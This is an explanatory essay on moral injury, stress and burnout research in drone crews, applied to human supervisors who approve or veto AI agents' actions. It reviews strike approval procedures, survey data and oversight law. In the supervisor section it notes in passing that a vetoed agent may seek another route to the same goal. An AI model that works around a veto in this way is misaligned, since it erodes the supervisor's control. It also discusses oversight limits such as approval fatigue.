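# What moral injury research on drone crews implies for supervisors of autonomous systems

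## Drone crews, moral injury and the job of approving a machine's actions

Moral injury is lasting distress, such as guilt, shame or loss of trust, from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs, or from being betrayed by people in authority. The idea grew out of clinical work with Vietnam veterans. Researchers have since looked for moral injury, along with stress and burnout, in the crews of armed drones, who watch people through cameras for hours or days, take part in killing some of them and go home when the shift ends.

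Drone crews' work has something in common with the newer job of supervisor, a person who approves or vetoes a machine's proposed actions. Some supervisors review targets that software proposes to armed forces. Others decide whether AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions) may run commands, delete files or move money. No study has yet measured moral injury in supervisors of AI agents, so whatever the drone research implies about them is a prediction.

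### How a Reaper strike happens

The MQ-9 Reaper is an aircraft-sized drone that carries missiles and bombs. A team near the war zone launches and lands it, while the crew that flies the mission sits in a ground control station, often on another continent. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force (RAF) chaplain, interviewed 66 current and former British crew members and 24 of their partners. He described the crew's three roles in an interview by Brookman-Byrne (2020), *‘There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies’*. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons. The sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons onto the target, and the mission intelligence coordinator makes sure the crew is watching, or hitting, the right people.

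Drone crews spend much of their time watching. AINonline (2014) reported that British crews in 2014 worked shifts of eight and a half hours, with two two-hour spells at the controls, and stayed in the job for two and a half to three years. Crews of the RAF's Tornado strike jets, by contrast, deployed to Afghanistan for six months at a time. A former RAF Reaper pilot, whose interview appears in Geographical Imaginations' *The Grim Reaper*, recalled knowing an area so well that he would notice when something had moved since the week before. Campo's *Distance in War*, a study based on interviews with more than a hundred US crew members who had killed by drone, describes a pilot and sensor operator working with video screens, maps, displays of the aircraft's condition and nearly ten separate means of communication.

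US forces plan some strikes well in advance, and specialists vet the target before any crew receives it. Most strikes by the Air Force wing that Thompson described in *Cleared hot* follow a faster procedure, for targets that turn up during a mission. The crew reports what it has found to a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs air attacks for troops on the ground, and the controller passes the report to the ground force commander. A targeting specialist estimates the likely damage to people and property nearby. A military lawyer checks that the strike would be proportionate and otherwise lawful. If the commander is satisfied, he asks the first one-star officer in his chain of command for approval. The process can take a few minutes or several hours.

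The controller then reads the crew a "nine-line" brief, a fixed format that includes the target's description and location and the distance to the nearest friendly troops. Under an older edition of *JP 3-09.3*, the US doctrine for close air support, the crew checks the location for itself and reads back the target's elevation and coordinates. On the attack run the controller says "cleared hot", which permits the pilot to release a weapon on that pass. The pilot fires, and the sensor operator holds a laser on the target until impact, while both watch on separate screens. The controller can be far from the target. Brady (2020) described a strike on a convoy in the campaign against Islamic State in which the controller was hundreds of kilometres away, working by satellite radio.

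After the explosion, the crew keeps watching because it has to assess the damage. The retired air vice-marshal Mason noted in *Reaper Force*, a review of Lee's book of the same name, that the crew sees human remains close up and the reactions of people who come to the scene. Lee calls this a "distance paradox" because the crew is physically far from the people it watches but visually and emotionally close to them. One intelligence coordinator told Lee about helping to kill two Islamic State fighters, then driving home in 38 minutes and being handed his baby.

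A crew member can object at several points. The controller's clearance is permission, not an order. Chapa (2018), in *Inside Britain's Reaper Force*, compared the arrangement to the two keys in a nuclear silo, because the controller must give clearance and the pilot must "consent to release". In the RAF, the pilot, as captain, makes the final decision. US doctrine, however, gives the commander on the ground authority and responsibility for any weapon used, so a pilot may feel responsible for a death that the formal rules assign to someone else.

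Lee's interviews include examples of refusal. In one, an armed man came out of a compound in a Taliban area as friendly troops approached. The crew had every approval it needed, but small details looked wrong, and the pilot insisted that the man was a farmer. "Brothers are going to die because of you," the controller told him over the radio. From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview* retells another case, in which an acting sergeant working as an intelligence coordinator outside the aircrew objected, correctly, that the supposed parcel on the back of the target vehicle was a child. Campo heard 22 accounts of crew members who had questioned an instruction to strike and believed that they had prevented unintended casualties. These are the crews' own stories, and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. Lee asked volunteers for their most memorable experiences, so his book is good evidence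 that such refusals happen but can't show how often.

After clearance, the controller can still call an abort before release. Once a missile is in the air, the sensor operator can sometimes steer it to a safer spot, and Mason reports that the RAF plans every strike with that option. According to the American doctrine, however, a weapon's flight typically lasts under 30 seconds, the call to divert it must come very early to make much difference, and staff should not present the manoeuvre to commanders as a workable way of reducing civilian harm.

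Refusing to fire also does not guarantee that the target survives. An interviewer for Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones, recounted a case from the memoir of Matt Martin, an American mission commander. In 2006 a British pilot flying a US Predator drone hesitated over a strike in Afghanistan, apparently because of British rules of engagement. Martin sent an American crew to take over, and the strike went ahead.

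### Betrayal and transgression

Most of the research draws on two definitions of moral injury, and *Acceptance and commitment therapy for moral injury* describes both. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who introduced the term in 1994, defined it as a "betrayal of what's right" by a person in authority when the stakes are high. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues defined it more broadly as the lasting psychological, social, spiritual and other effects of carrying out, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that go against deeply held moral beliefs. Under this broader definition, people can suffer moral injury from their own actions, even if no leader did anything wrong.

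A sensor operator who guides a missile onto a house and then sees a child's body has taken part in something that may violate her own beliefs. If she later learns that her leaders had known about the child, the same strike also involves a betrayal. Researchers call the strike a morally injurious event, or more cautiously a potentially morally injurious event, to distinguish exposure from the injury itself.

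Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of measurement in moral injury care* that people may see their conduct as a moral violation even when it was consistent with the rules of engagement or a medical code of ethics. In a talk for the University of Portsmouth, Lee described this as the difference between "is it legal and is it right?" The lawyer and the damage estimate in the approval chain address whether a strike is legal, but they may do little for a crew member troubled by whether it was right.

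Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosed disorder of re-experiencing, avoidance and heightened arousal after a traumatic event. It usually arises from threat and fear, which moral injury does not require, as Lentz, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues (2021) explain in *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on police officers, paramedics and firefighters. A driver who survives a roadside bomb, relives the blast and can no longer bear to enter a vehicle fits the pattern of PTSD. One of Campo's interviewees, who had been in no physical danger, shows something closer to moral injury. He could not get the image of the man he had killed out of his mind. Four days later he began thinking about a child growing up without a father, and after about two weeks he broke down and sought help, wanting to know "if God was OK with what I was doing".

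The intrusive image in that account would also fit PTSD, which often occurs together with moral injury. Working at a distance does not rule out PTSD, because under the American diagnostic criteria, repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events through a screen counts if it is part of the person's work.

Burnout is a response to chronic work stress. Researchers measure it as exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of effectiveness, where cynicism means growing detached from the work and doubting its worth. An intelligence coordinator who is worn out by rotating shifts and no longer thinks the missions achieve anything is burned out, even if they have not seen a strike in months or violated any moral belief. Campo cites a 2011 Air Force study that traced emotional exhaustion in drone crews mainly to shift work and long hours.

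The related idea of "moral distress" comes from research on nurses. The philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term for the experience of knowing the right thing to do when institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to do it. Lentz and colleagues describe an unsettled debate over whether moral distress is a milder form of moral injury or a separate state from a different profession's literature.

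### How researchers measure it

Much of the military research on moral injury uses the Moral Injury Events Scale, a nine-item questionnaire. Statisticians have disagreed about what the items measure. A 2013 analysis sorted them into transgressions and betrayal, and a later one split the transgressions into other people's and one's own. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) gave the scale to American drone personnel and arrived at three similar facets: witnessing, one's own acts, and betrayal.

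A well-known flaw of the scale is that its total score mixes events with their effects. Respondents rate whether they saw things that were morally wrong, then whether having witnessed immoral acts troubles them. The items on their own acts come in similar pairs, and those on betrayal are about feeling betrayed. Someone who saw a great deal but isn't troubled by it can therefore get the same total as someone who saw less but is deeply troubled.

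Griffin and colleagues class the scale as a measure of exposure, and their results indicate that exposure is a poor guide to injury. In their survey of 1,232 US combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders, 47.3% reported at least one potentially morally injurious event, but only 6.0% screened positive for probable moral injury. Among the 645 people whose descriptions of an event the researchers accepted as valid, about three quarters had minimal symptoms, a fifth had moderate symptoms and 5.1% had severe ones.

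Newer questionnaires measure symptoms directly. The survey used the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, in which respondents first report whether they did, failed to do or witnessed something, and describe it. They then rate 18 reactions to that event over the past month, such as guilt, withdrawal from others and thoughts that they should have done more. Each item scores from 0 to 4, and a total of 27 or more indicates probable moral injury. The researchers excluded 279 cases because the written description was too vague or described something else, such as a failure to reach personal goals. A questionnaire with only tick-boxes would have counted those people as exposed. Litz and colleagues have developed another symptom measure, the Moral Injury Outcome Scale.

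The symptom scales do not clearly separate moral injury from other conditions. Of the 33 people with severe symptoms in the survey, only three had normal scores for both post-traumatic stress and depression. Screening for those two conditions alone would therefore miss some cases. Researchers could give the Moral Injury and Distress Scale to supervisors of AI systems without first rewriting it for life outside the military, because its developers tested it on civilians as well as veterans.

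Moral injury is still not a psychiatric diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR, has long listed "Religious or Spiritual Problem" among the conditions that may deserve a clinician's attention but are not disorders. In December 2024 the association's trustees voted to add "Moral" to the category's name, according to *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, and the change appeared in the manual's September 2025 update. *Defining Moral Injury* quotes the new wording, in which moral problems include experiences that "disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong" or disrupt a person's sense that they, other people or institutions are good.

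Some specialists don't want moral injury to become a diagnosis. Several of the experts interviewed for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* feared that a diagnosis would treat a sound moral reaction as an illness and leave the individual to recover from what an organisation had done. *Moral orienting systems* raises a similar worry about the new category itself. The objection is especially strong when the injury is a betrayal, because someone other than the patient is then at fault.

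### The supervisor of an autonomous system

A supervisor of a military system may receive a proposed target, with its location and the data that led the software to select it. An AI agent that writes software or handles a company's accounts may ask for permission to run a command, change a file or make a payment. Each request has a much larger record behind it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other software, all of which the agent generates faster than a person can meaningfully review.

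Some systems act only if the supervisor approves. A veto blocks the proposed action, but the agent may look for another route to the same goal and make a new request. Other systems proceed unless the supervisor steps in, so doing nothing counts as consent. Some supervisors are formally responsible for decisions but lack the time, information or authority to change them, so their control is only nominal.

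Two problems recur in research on this kind of work: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and approval fatigue, the loss of scrutiny that comes with repeated requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person approving an agent's steps is often also the person who wants the task done, and so has to pursue a goal while checking the steps taken toward it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own reports and includes no new experiment.

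Organisations create these posts partly because testing cannot cover everything. An agent is useful because it works out its own steps, and nobody can list every possible sequence beforehand, so some checking has to happen while the system runs. Another reason is that the law requires human oversight of some systems. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, makers of systems classed as high-risk, including many that employers use in hiring, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

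The Act exempts systems built or used exclusively for military purposes. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Article 14 of the Act does not generally require approval of each action either. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Employers and armed forces therefore have considerable freedom to design the job, including how many requests one person must judge and how much time they get for each. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they can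 realistically do it for every decision.

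## Stress, exhaustion and cynicism among drone crews

Most published figures on drone crews' mental health come from anonymous surveys of Predator and Reaper crews, which the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine began around 2010. The psychologist Wayne Chappelle worked on nearly all of them. The early surveys covered distress, PTSD symptoms and burnout but not moral injury.

### Distress and PTSD symptoms in 2010 and 2012

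For the 2010 survey, researchers visited drone units across the United States and gave crews paper forms in large groups or at mission debriefings. They received 670 responses, an estimated response rate of 39%. About 20% of respondents were in high distress and 5% were at high risk of PTSD. Some commanders wondered whether unusual events at the time had affected the results, and Air Force leaders asked for a web version that crews could fill in at their workstations. In 2012, 1,094 people from 17 squadrons completed it, an estimated response rate of 49%. Of these respondents, 10.72% were in high distress and 1.57% were at high risk of PTSD, as Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) reported in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*.

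Both surveys used the same two questionnaires. The distress questionnaire has 45 items about the past week, including sleep, mood and getting along with other people. Totals run from 0 to 180, and the researchers counted 63 or more as high distress. The PTSD checklist lists 17 symptoms, and respondents rate how much each has bothered them over the past month, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Totals run from 17 to 85, and 50 or more counts as high risk. A high score on either questionnaire is a reason for a clinical interview but is not itself a diagnosis.

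In 2010, 2% of airmen in noncombat jobs at the same installation as the drone crews were at high risk of PTSD. Estimates for soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan ranged from 12% to 17%. Drone crews appeared to be at somewhat higher risk than the noncombat airmen and much lower risk than the returning soldiers. By 2012, the crews' rate was also about 2%.

The drop in distress is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence intervals (17–22% in 2010 and 9–12% in 2012) do not overlap. Crews may really have become less distressed. After the first survey, the Air Force placed psychologists with top-secret clearances in active-duty drone units, and several units made their shift rotations more predictable.

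However, the researchers changed their method between 2010 and 2012. In 2010 they met crews in person, sometimes around a mission. In 2012 crews received an email from their commanders with a link and answered at work, and some may have disclosed less because they doubted that their answers were anonymous. The switch could also have led crews to disclose more, because there is some evidence that people disclose more to a computer than on paper. The researchers did not compare the two formats directly, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from the change of method. Chappelle and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two years.

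The two groups of respondents also differed in time in post and shift work. In 2010, 64% had been in their post for more than two years, compared with 42% in 2012. In the 2012 data, people with more than two years in post were about twice as likely as newer colleagues to be in high distress. At those rates, if the 2012 respondents had served as long as those in 2010, their rate of high distress would have risen only from about 11% to between 12% and 13%. The share of respondents on evening or night shifts rose from 43% to 82%, which should have made the 2012 results worse.

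Papers based on the 2012 survey report PTSD rates of 1.57% and 4.3%, and the difference comes from the scoring rule. The lower figure counts people whose symptom ratings add up to 50 or more. The higher figure, from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), counts people whose symptoms fit the pattern in the DSM-IV, the diagnostic manual of the time: at least one symptom of re-experiencing, three of avoidance and two of heightened arousal, all at least moderate. Someone with six such symptoms at a moderate level and none of the other 11 would score only 29. Of the 1,084 people in the 2014 analysis, 17 scored 50 or more, and all 17 fitted the DSM-IV pattern. Another 30 fitted it with scores between 37 and 49.

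The 50-point rule produces fewer false alarms, so some researchers recommend it for estimating how common PTSD is in a military population. The pattern rule also identifies people with milder symptoms, who may still need help. Neither rule can show that drone work caused the symptoms. A quarter of respondents had deployed to combat before joining a drone unit, and the survey had no questions about which traumatic events anyone had experienced. Some symptoms may come from the work schedule. Among crew members who did not fit the PTSD pattern, 32% had at least moderate trouble sleeping, as might be expected of people whose shifts change every month or two.

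### Medical records and the British survey

Fewer drone crew members are diagnosed with PTSD than score high on a questionnaire. Otto and Webber's 2013 review of Air Force medical records, which Chappelle and colleagues cite, found that fewer than 1% of drone crew members had been diagnosed with PTSD and treated for it. Mental health problems were about as common among drone crews as among pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed.

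Air Force medical records from October 2003 to June 2019 cover 2,687 drone pilots, 6,793 sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, 13,384 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed, and about 840,000 people in other Air Force jobs. After adjustment for age, sex, race and number of deployments, drone pilots had new diagnoses of mental disorders or behavioural problems at 0.44 times the rate of people in those other jobs. Sensor operators and intelligence coordinators had about the same overall rate as people in those jobs (a ratio of 0.97), but their rate of PTSD diagnoses was 32% higher.

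In these figures, drone pilots had fewer diagnoses than most of the Air Force but more than pilots of crewed aircraft, whose adjusted ratio was only 0.31. The second comparison is consistent with a 2023 literature review led by the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm. According to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), the review concluded that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms in general than crews of crewed aircraft.

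Pilots must meet stricter mental and physical standards than most airmen, so a low rate of disorder may partly reflect selection. They also have strong reasons to avoid a diagnosis. In the same records, drone pilots had 32% more diagnoses of sleep disorders than people in other Air Force jobs. Shift work could explain the difference, but pilots may also find it easier to tell a doctor about bad sleep than about depression.

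*Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) found that none of the respondents from British crews had probable PTSD, but 30% had symptoms below that threshold that were likely to impair their work. Twenty percent scored in the range for moderate depressive symptoms on another questionnaire, and 41% reported potentially hazardous drinking. Seventy percent said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning.

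The drone crews were at no greater risk of mental health problems than other groups in the British armed forces. Similar studies had not examined impairment, though, so it is hard to tell whether a 70% rate of impairment is unusual. An employer who checked only for PTSD would have found no cases, even though most of the crew members said their symptoms were interfering with their lives.

### Reasons to stay silent

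A US Air Force pilot diagnosed with a mental disorder loses flying status until treatment has succeeded and the service grants a waiver. Even then, the pilot often has to wait three months to a year before flying again. In the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, said that crew members also lost flying status if they took a common type of antidepressant, and that getting help had made it harder for him to keep the medical certificate he needed for the job. His account is one person's testimony, published by an advocacy group, but it illustrates a strong incentive to avoid seeking help.

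Crew members also worry about promotion and their security clearances. *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) cited earlier work in which distressed crew members were very unlikely to seek care because they feared for their careers. Someone upset by a classified mission also cannot describe it to a therapist who lacks the right clearance. Medical records therefore undercount disorders among people who have reasons to hide them, and the undercount may be worse for pilots than for people whose jobs do not depend on passing a flight medical exam.

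Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but people can still play down their symptoms or ignore the survey email. In 2012 the response rate was 57% in the Air Force's main combat command, 47% in the Air National Guard and 27% in special operations. Crew members in distress may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the measured rate of symptoms, or less likely, which would lower it. Among those who responded, 4.3% fitted the PTSD pattern. The rate for all crew members would have been about 6.5% if the half who did not respond had fitted it twice as often, and about 2% if none of them had. Either figure would still be below most estimates for troops returning from combat.

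### Burnout and the causes crews name first

High burnout scores are much more common than high PTSD scores. The surveys used the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a 16-item questionnaire with separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and the person's sense of effectiveness. Respondents rate how often each statement applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (daily). One cynicism item is "I have become less enthusiastic about my work." Exhaustion and cynicism have five items each, so each score runs from 0 to 30, and the researchers counted 20 or more as high. A person would reach that threshold if all five statements applied about once a week.

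Ouma and colleagues surveyed 296 active-duty pilots and sensor operators and 130 from the National Guard and Reserve. In the survey, 26% of the active-duty group and 14% of the Guard and Reserve group had high exhaustion, and 16% and 7%, respectively, had high cynicism. Very few people in either group had a low sense of effectiveness, and the difference between the groups on this measure was not statistically significant.

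Longer hours are one possible explanation. About 57% of active-duty respondents said they spent more than 50 hours a week operating drones, compared with 20% in the Guard and Reserve, although the active-duty figures add up to 109% and so contain an error. Active-duty crews also worried more about their careers. Many had trained to fly crewed aircraft before the Air Force moved them to drones, sometimes against their wishes. They thought the assignment was temporary, but demand for drone missions kept them there. They complained of remote bases, long commutes and an unclear path to promotion.

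The comparison has weaknesses. About half of the Guard and Reserve respondents were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the active-duty group, and the researchers did not adjust for age. They had also decided in advance that a difference in average scores would matter operationally only if it reached half a standard deviation, and the differences in exhaustion (0.42) and cynicism (0.37) were both smaller.

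In the 2012 survey, about 20% of respondents had high exhaustion, 11% had high cynicism and 3% had a low sense of effectiveness (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014, *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper "drone" operators*). At least seven in ten of the highly cynical respondents therefore did not have a low sense of effectiveness. A crew member can lose enthusiasm for the work, or doubt its worth, and still feel that they do it well.

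Burnout also seems to have changed less than distress. In the earlier survey by Ouma and colleagues, the overall rates were about 23% for exhaustion and 13% for cynicism. The comparison is rough because that survey left out intelligence coordinators, but it suggests that any measures that caused the apparent fall in distress did less to reduce burnout.

When researchers asked crews to write down their main sources of stress at work, the answers were mostly about staffing and schedules. In 2012 the top stressors were:

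- too few people to cover the shifts, which led to cancelled leave
- long hours, such as six-day weeks or four 12-hour shifts in a row
- rotation between day, evening and night shifts, often with little predictability
- extra duties and paperwork on top of flying missions

The 2010 list was similar, except that crews named the daily switch between war and home life instead of extra duties. Combat was not among the top stressors in either year. The statistical results in Chappelle and colleagues also linked distress to working conditions. High distress was about twice as likely among crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week, among those who worked evenings or nights, and among those with more than two years in the job.

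These survey results do not show that killing on screen is harmless. A survey of common stressors is a poor way to detect the effects of a rare event, such as a strike that kills civilians. A crew member who rotates shifts every month but takes part in a distressing strike only once in a year would have good reason to name shifts as the main source of stress at work. The invitation to the 2012 survey also told crews that the results would help their leaders understand the sources of distress, which may have encouraged them to mention problems that leaders could fix. Chappelle and colleagues warn that some individuals may find weapon strikes and live footage of combat highly stressful, even though combat did not rank near the top for the group.

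### Analysts who watch the same video

Drone video also goes to intelligence analysts at other bases, who help to identify targets, warn troops of danger and assess damage after a strike. They do not fly the aircraft or release its weapons. *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2011 survey of 411 of these analysts and compares them with 152 technicians who maintained their systems and 200 airmen in support and logistics jobs at the same installations. About 30% of the people in participating units responded. The shares above the cut-offs were as follows.

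| Measure | Analysts | Technicians | Support and logistics airmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exhaustion | 26.6% | 11.2% | 7.6% |
| High cynicism | 20.8% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| High distress | 16.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| High risk of PTSD | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

These figures come from the text of the report, whose summary table gives slightly different numbers for some. Analysts had about twice the technicians' rates of high exhaustion and distress, and their cynicism was also higher, but their PTSD rate was not. Analysts named long hours, low staffing and management problems as their main sources of stress, much as drone crews had.

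An experimental 14-item questionnaire measured how often the analysts saw or heard combat, including deaths. Those with high exposure were 3.9 times as likely as those with low exposure to report high exhaustion, and were also more likely to report high cynicism. Analysts who did not put combat at the top of their list may still have been affected by it. But the high-exposure group had only 32 people, and the comparison does not separate the effects of combat from those of workload, since analysts who watch the most fighting may also work the most nights. Night-shift analysts were 3.2 times as likely as day workers to report high cynicism, and people who slept four hours or less before work were 5.5 times as likely as those who slept more to report high exhaustion.

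*Sources and Levels of Stress among 70th Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2015) reports an early 2013 survey of a wing whose intelligence staff mainly intercept and analyse communications and rarely handle combat footage. Of its intelligence operators, 15.6% were highly exhausted, well below the rate for the video analysts. Less exposure to combat video might explain the difference, but so might working hours, since about 62% of these operators worked standard day shifts and 80% worked no more than 50 hours a week. Their most common complaints were about leadership and poor communication within the organisation.

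For supervisors of AI systems, the results from analysts may be more relevant than those from pilots. Analysts spend their shifts judging information on screens under time pressure, and other people act on what they report. They had high rates of exhaustion and cynicism even though they released no weapons. But their job still involved war, so the surveys don't show how much burnout would remain if the decisions were about software or payments.

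### From workload to cynicism

The job demands-resources model, a standard theory in occupational psychology, offers an explanation for these patterns. Demands are the parts of a job that require sustained effort, such as long shifts, constant watching or frequent schedule changes. Resources help people meet those demands or make the effort worthwhile. They include enough staff, some control over the schedule, clear information from leaders, support from colleagues and a chance of promotion.

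According to the model, high demands without enough time to recover lead to exhaustion. A lack of resources leads people to withdraw from the work, because their effort seems to achieve little or go unrewarded. Exhaustion can also increase cynicism directly. Ouma and colleagues suggest that highly cynical people may be distancing themselves from the work to cope with exhausting demands.

Suppose a sensor operator's squadron is short of people. She works six days a week, and her shift changes every month before she has adjusted to the last one. Yackley told the Special Operations Association of America that he watched eight screens at once and that experienced operators sometimes had to stay at the controls after a shift of eight to 12 hours. Under these conditions the operator starts each shift tired. She asks for a transfer and gets no clear answer, and nobody tells her what became of the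 people she spent weeks watching. Caring about each mission now takes more energy than she has and gives her little in return, so she cares less. In the model's terms, the long hours have exhausted her, and the lack of prospects and information has made her more likely to withdraw.

Active-duty crews reported heavier demands, worse career prospects, and more exhaustion and cynicism than Guard crews, which is consistent with this account. If the model is right, cutting active-duty crews' hours would reduce exhaustion but might leave much of the cynicism until someone also dealt with assignments and promotion, though none of these surveys tested that.

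*Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress* used the model to analyse data from 496 Air Force drone personnel during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers proposed that worries about the pandemic added to particular stressors at work, which led to burnout, which in turn led to psychological distress. Their first version fitted the data only moderately well. Removing links that were not statistically significant and adding two others improved the fit and left seven main pathways. Several of these pathways met at each of five variables, including workload, communication by leaders and exhaustion.

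That result is compatible with the demands-resources account, but it does not establish whether the distress came before or after the perceptions of workload and leadership. Someone who is already distressed may find the same workload heavier and the same leader less helpful. The researchers also revised their chain after seeing how well it fitted the data, so it needs testing on different people.

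A high cynicism score can also have different causes. Two crew members may both doubt the worth of their work, one because of months of night shifts and the other because of a strike that seemed wrong or a leader who seemed dishonest. They would get the same score on the burnout questionnaire. More staff and steadier shifts might help the first, but the second may have a moral injury that a better schedule would not relieve.

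### The study that Congress ordered

Each of these surveys questioned people once. Because the answers were anonymous, researchers could not follow the same person from 2010 to 2012 to see whether longer hours came before exhaustion or whether cynicism grew. They also had no measurements from before people joined a drone unit. The surveys missed people who had already left, and if the most exhausted people were the most likely to leave, the results understate how much burnout the job causes.

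In August 2025 Horsford, a member of Congress from Nevada, proposed that the Pentagon study the mental health of drone personnel, including people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets as well as those who operate the aircraft. Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) would require the Pentagon to measure the prevalence of PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury. The Pentagon would have to compare drone personnel with the crews of manned aircraft in combat and with people who had deployed in combat roles on the ground. It would also have to evaluate the effects of shift work, lost sleep, isolation, and watching deaths from a distance.

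Task & Purpose reported that a similar requirement became Section 737 of the annual defence bill. Congress enacted it as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The results were due to the armed services committees by December 2026, according to Army Times. In early December it was unclear whether the Pentagon had delivered them.

Unlike the older surveys, the study could measure moral injury, burnout, PTSD and workload in the same people. Researchers could then check whether cynical crew members are mainly overworked or mainly troubled by what they have done or seen. That comparison would depend heavily on whether the questionnaires measure symptoms of moral injury or only exposure to events that can cause it.

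Horsford's text does not require the Pentagon to follow anyone over time, so the study may again measure people at only one point. It is also likely to cover an older kind of drone warfare. Molly Campbell, who researches drones at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the work would mostly look back at long-range operations in the "war on terror" (*Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts*, 2025). American forces have had very little experience of the short-range drone combat common in Ukraine, where pilots may be under attack.

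## How remote strikes cause moral injury

The Air Force surveys linked exhaustion and cynicism mainly to long hours, changing shifts and understaffing. Moral injury needs a different explanation because it involves a wrong, or something that feels like one. A drone crew may watch a man for days, come to know him as a person, kill him, look at what the missile did, and later begin to doubt that he was the right man. Any of these stages can contribute to the injury.

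### Why distance does not protect the crew

For most of the twentieth century, airmen killed from increasingly far away and saw less of the people they killed. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* starts with the British pilot James McCudden, who shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards in January 1918. Bombers in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet. Leonard Cheshire, who bombed Cologne, wrote that the morale of the German citizen was burning, but he could not see any citizens from that height. By 2003 the RAF had a cruise missile that crews could fire from more than 500 kilometres away.

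At full zoom, according to Lee, a Reaper crew's view of events on the ground is not much different from McCudden's view at 100 yards. When armed drones arrived, several critics predicted that crews on another continent would kill as casually as people playing a video game. They assumed that distance itself had shielded the bomber crews, but those crews had also had a poor view.

Dave Blair, a Predator pilot, and Karen House, a counsellor to US drone crews, argue in *Avengers in Wrath* (2017) that a crew's closeness to a target depends on how clearly they see him on camera and how long they watch him. Reaper crews, like snipers, have a clear view and plenty of time to watch, unlike an artillery crew that fires at a map square and moves on to the next.

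Crews who watch a target for a long time see his ordinary life. One British pilot told Lee that a crew might follow a man for weeks and learn when he ate, drove to the mosque and relieved himself outdoors. They also saw him play with his children and help his wife. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, the ethicist Christian Enemark connects such scenes with an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. A First World War sniper was reluctant to shoot a German soldier who was taking a bath, because a man doing something so familiar stopped looking like an enemy.

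The job also requires a kind of empathy. To keep a laser on a moving man, a sensor operator has to imagine being him and guess what the man will do next. Blair and House describe an operator thinking that in the man's place he would sprint when he heard the missile, and shifting the crosshairs to match.

Knowing more about a target does not always make killing him worse. Blair and House distinguish "tragic" enemies, such as soldiers serving their country, from "malicious" ones, such as Islamic State leaders who had personally raped and murdered. They expect the risk of trauma to rise steadily the better a crew knows a tragic enemy. With a malicious enemy, they expect it to rise at first, then fall as the crew learns what he has done and whom he threatens. The risk would therefore be highest when the crew has watched him long enough to see him as a person but has not been told why he has to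 be killed.

Blair and House draw this as a curve, which they sketched from their experience with crews and did not fit to measurements. At the far end, crews have killed so often that they react very little. Blair and House see this as the greatest long-term risk rather than as recovery, because people who stop feeling anything about targets may also lose the ability to connect with their families.

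### The strike and what the crew sees afterwards

In July 2016 Lee sat behind a British sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the missile's half-minute flight, then exclaimed that his heart was "beating out of" his chest. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) quotes an operator who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper. To his surprise, his body reacted the same way each time, with a dry mouth, tense muscles and a sick feeling.

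A racing heart during a strike suggests that drone crews are not detached in the way a gamer might be, although it is not itself moral injury. The crew is safe, but an imprecise shot may kill civilians or the troops the crew is supposed to protect. Squadron colleagues, commanders and intelligence agencies may be watching the same video live, and the squadron may replay it at the next morning's briefing.

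Lee reports that a pilot may begin the strike approval process five or six times for every weapon released. A crew member he calls Ross found cancelled strikes harder than completed ones, because the crew had to leave behind someone who might go on to kill.

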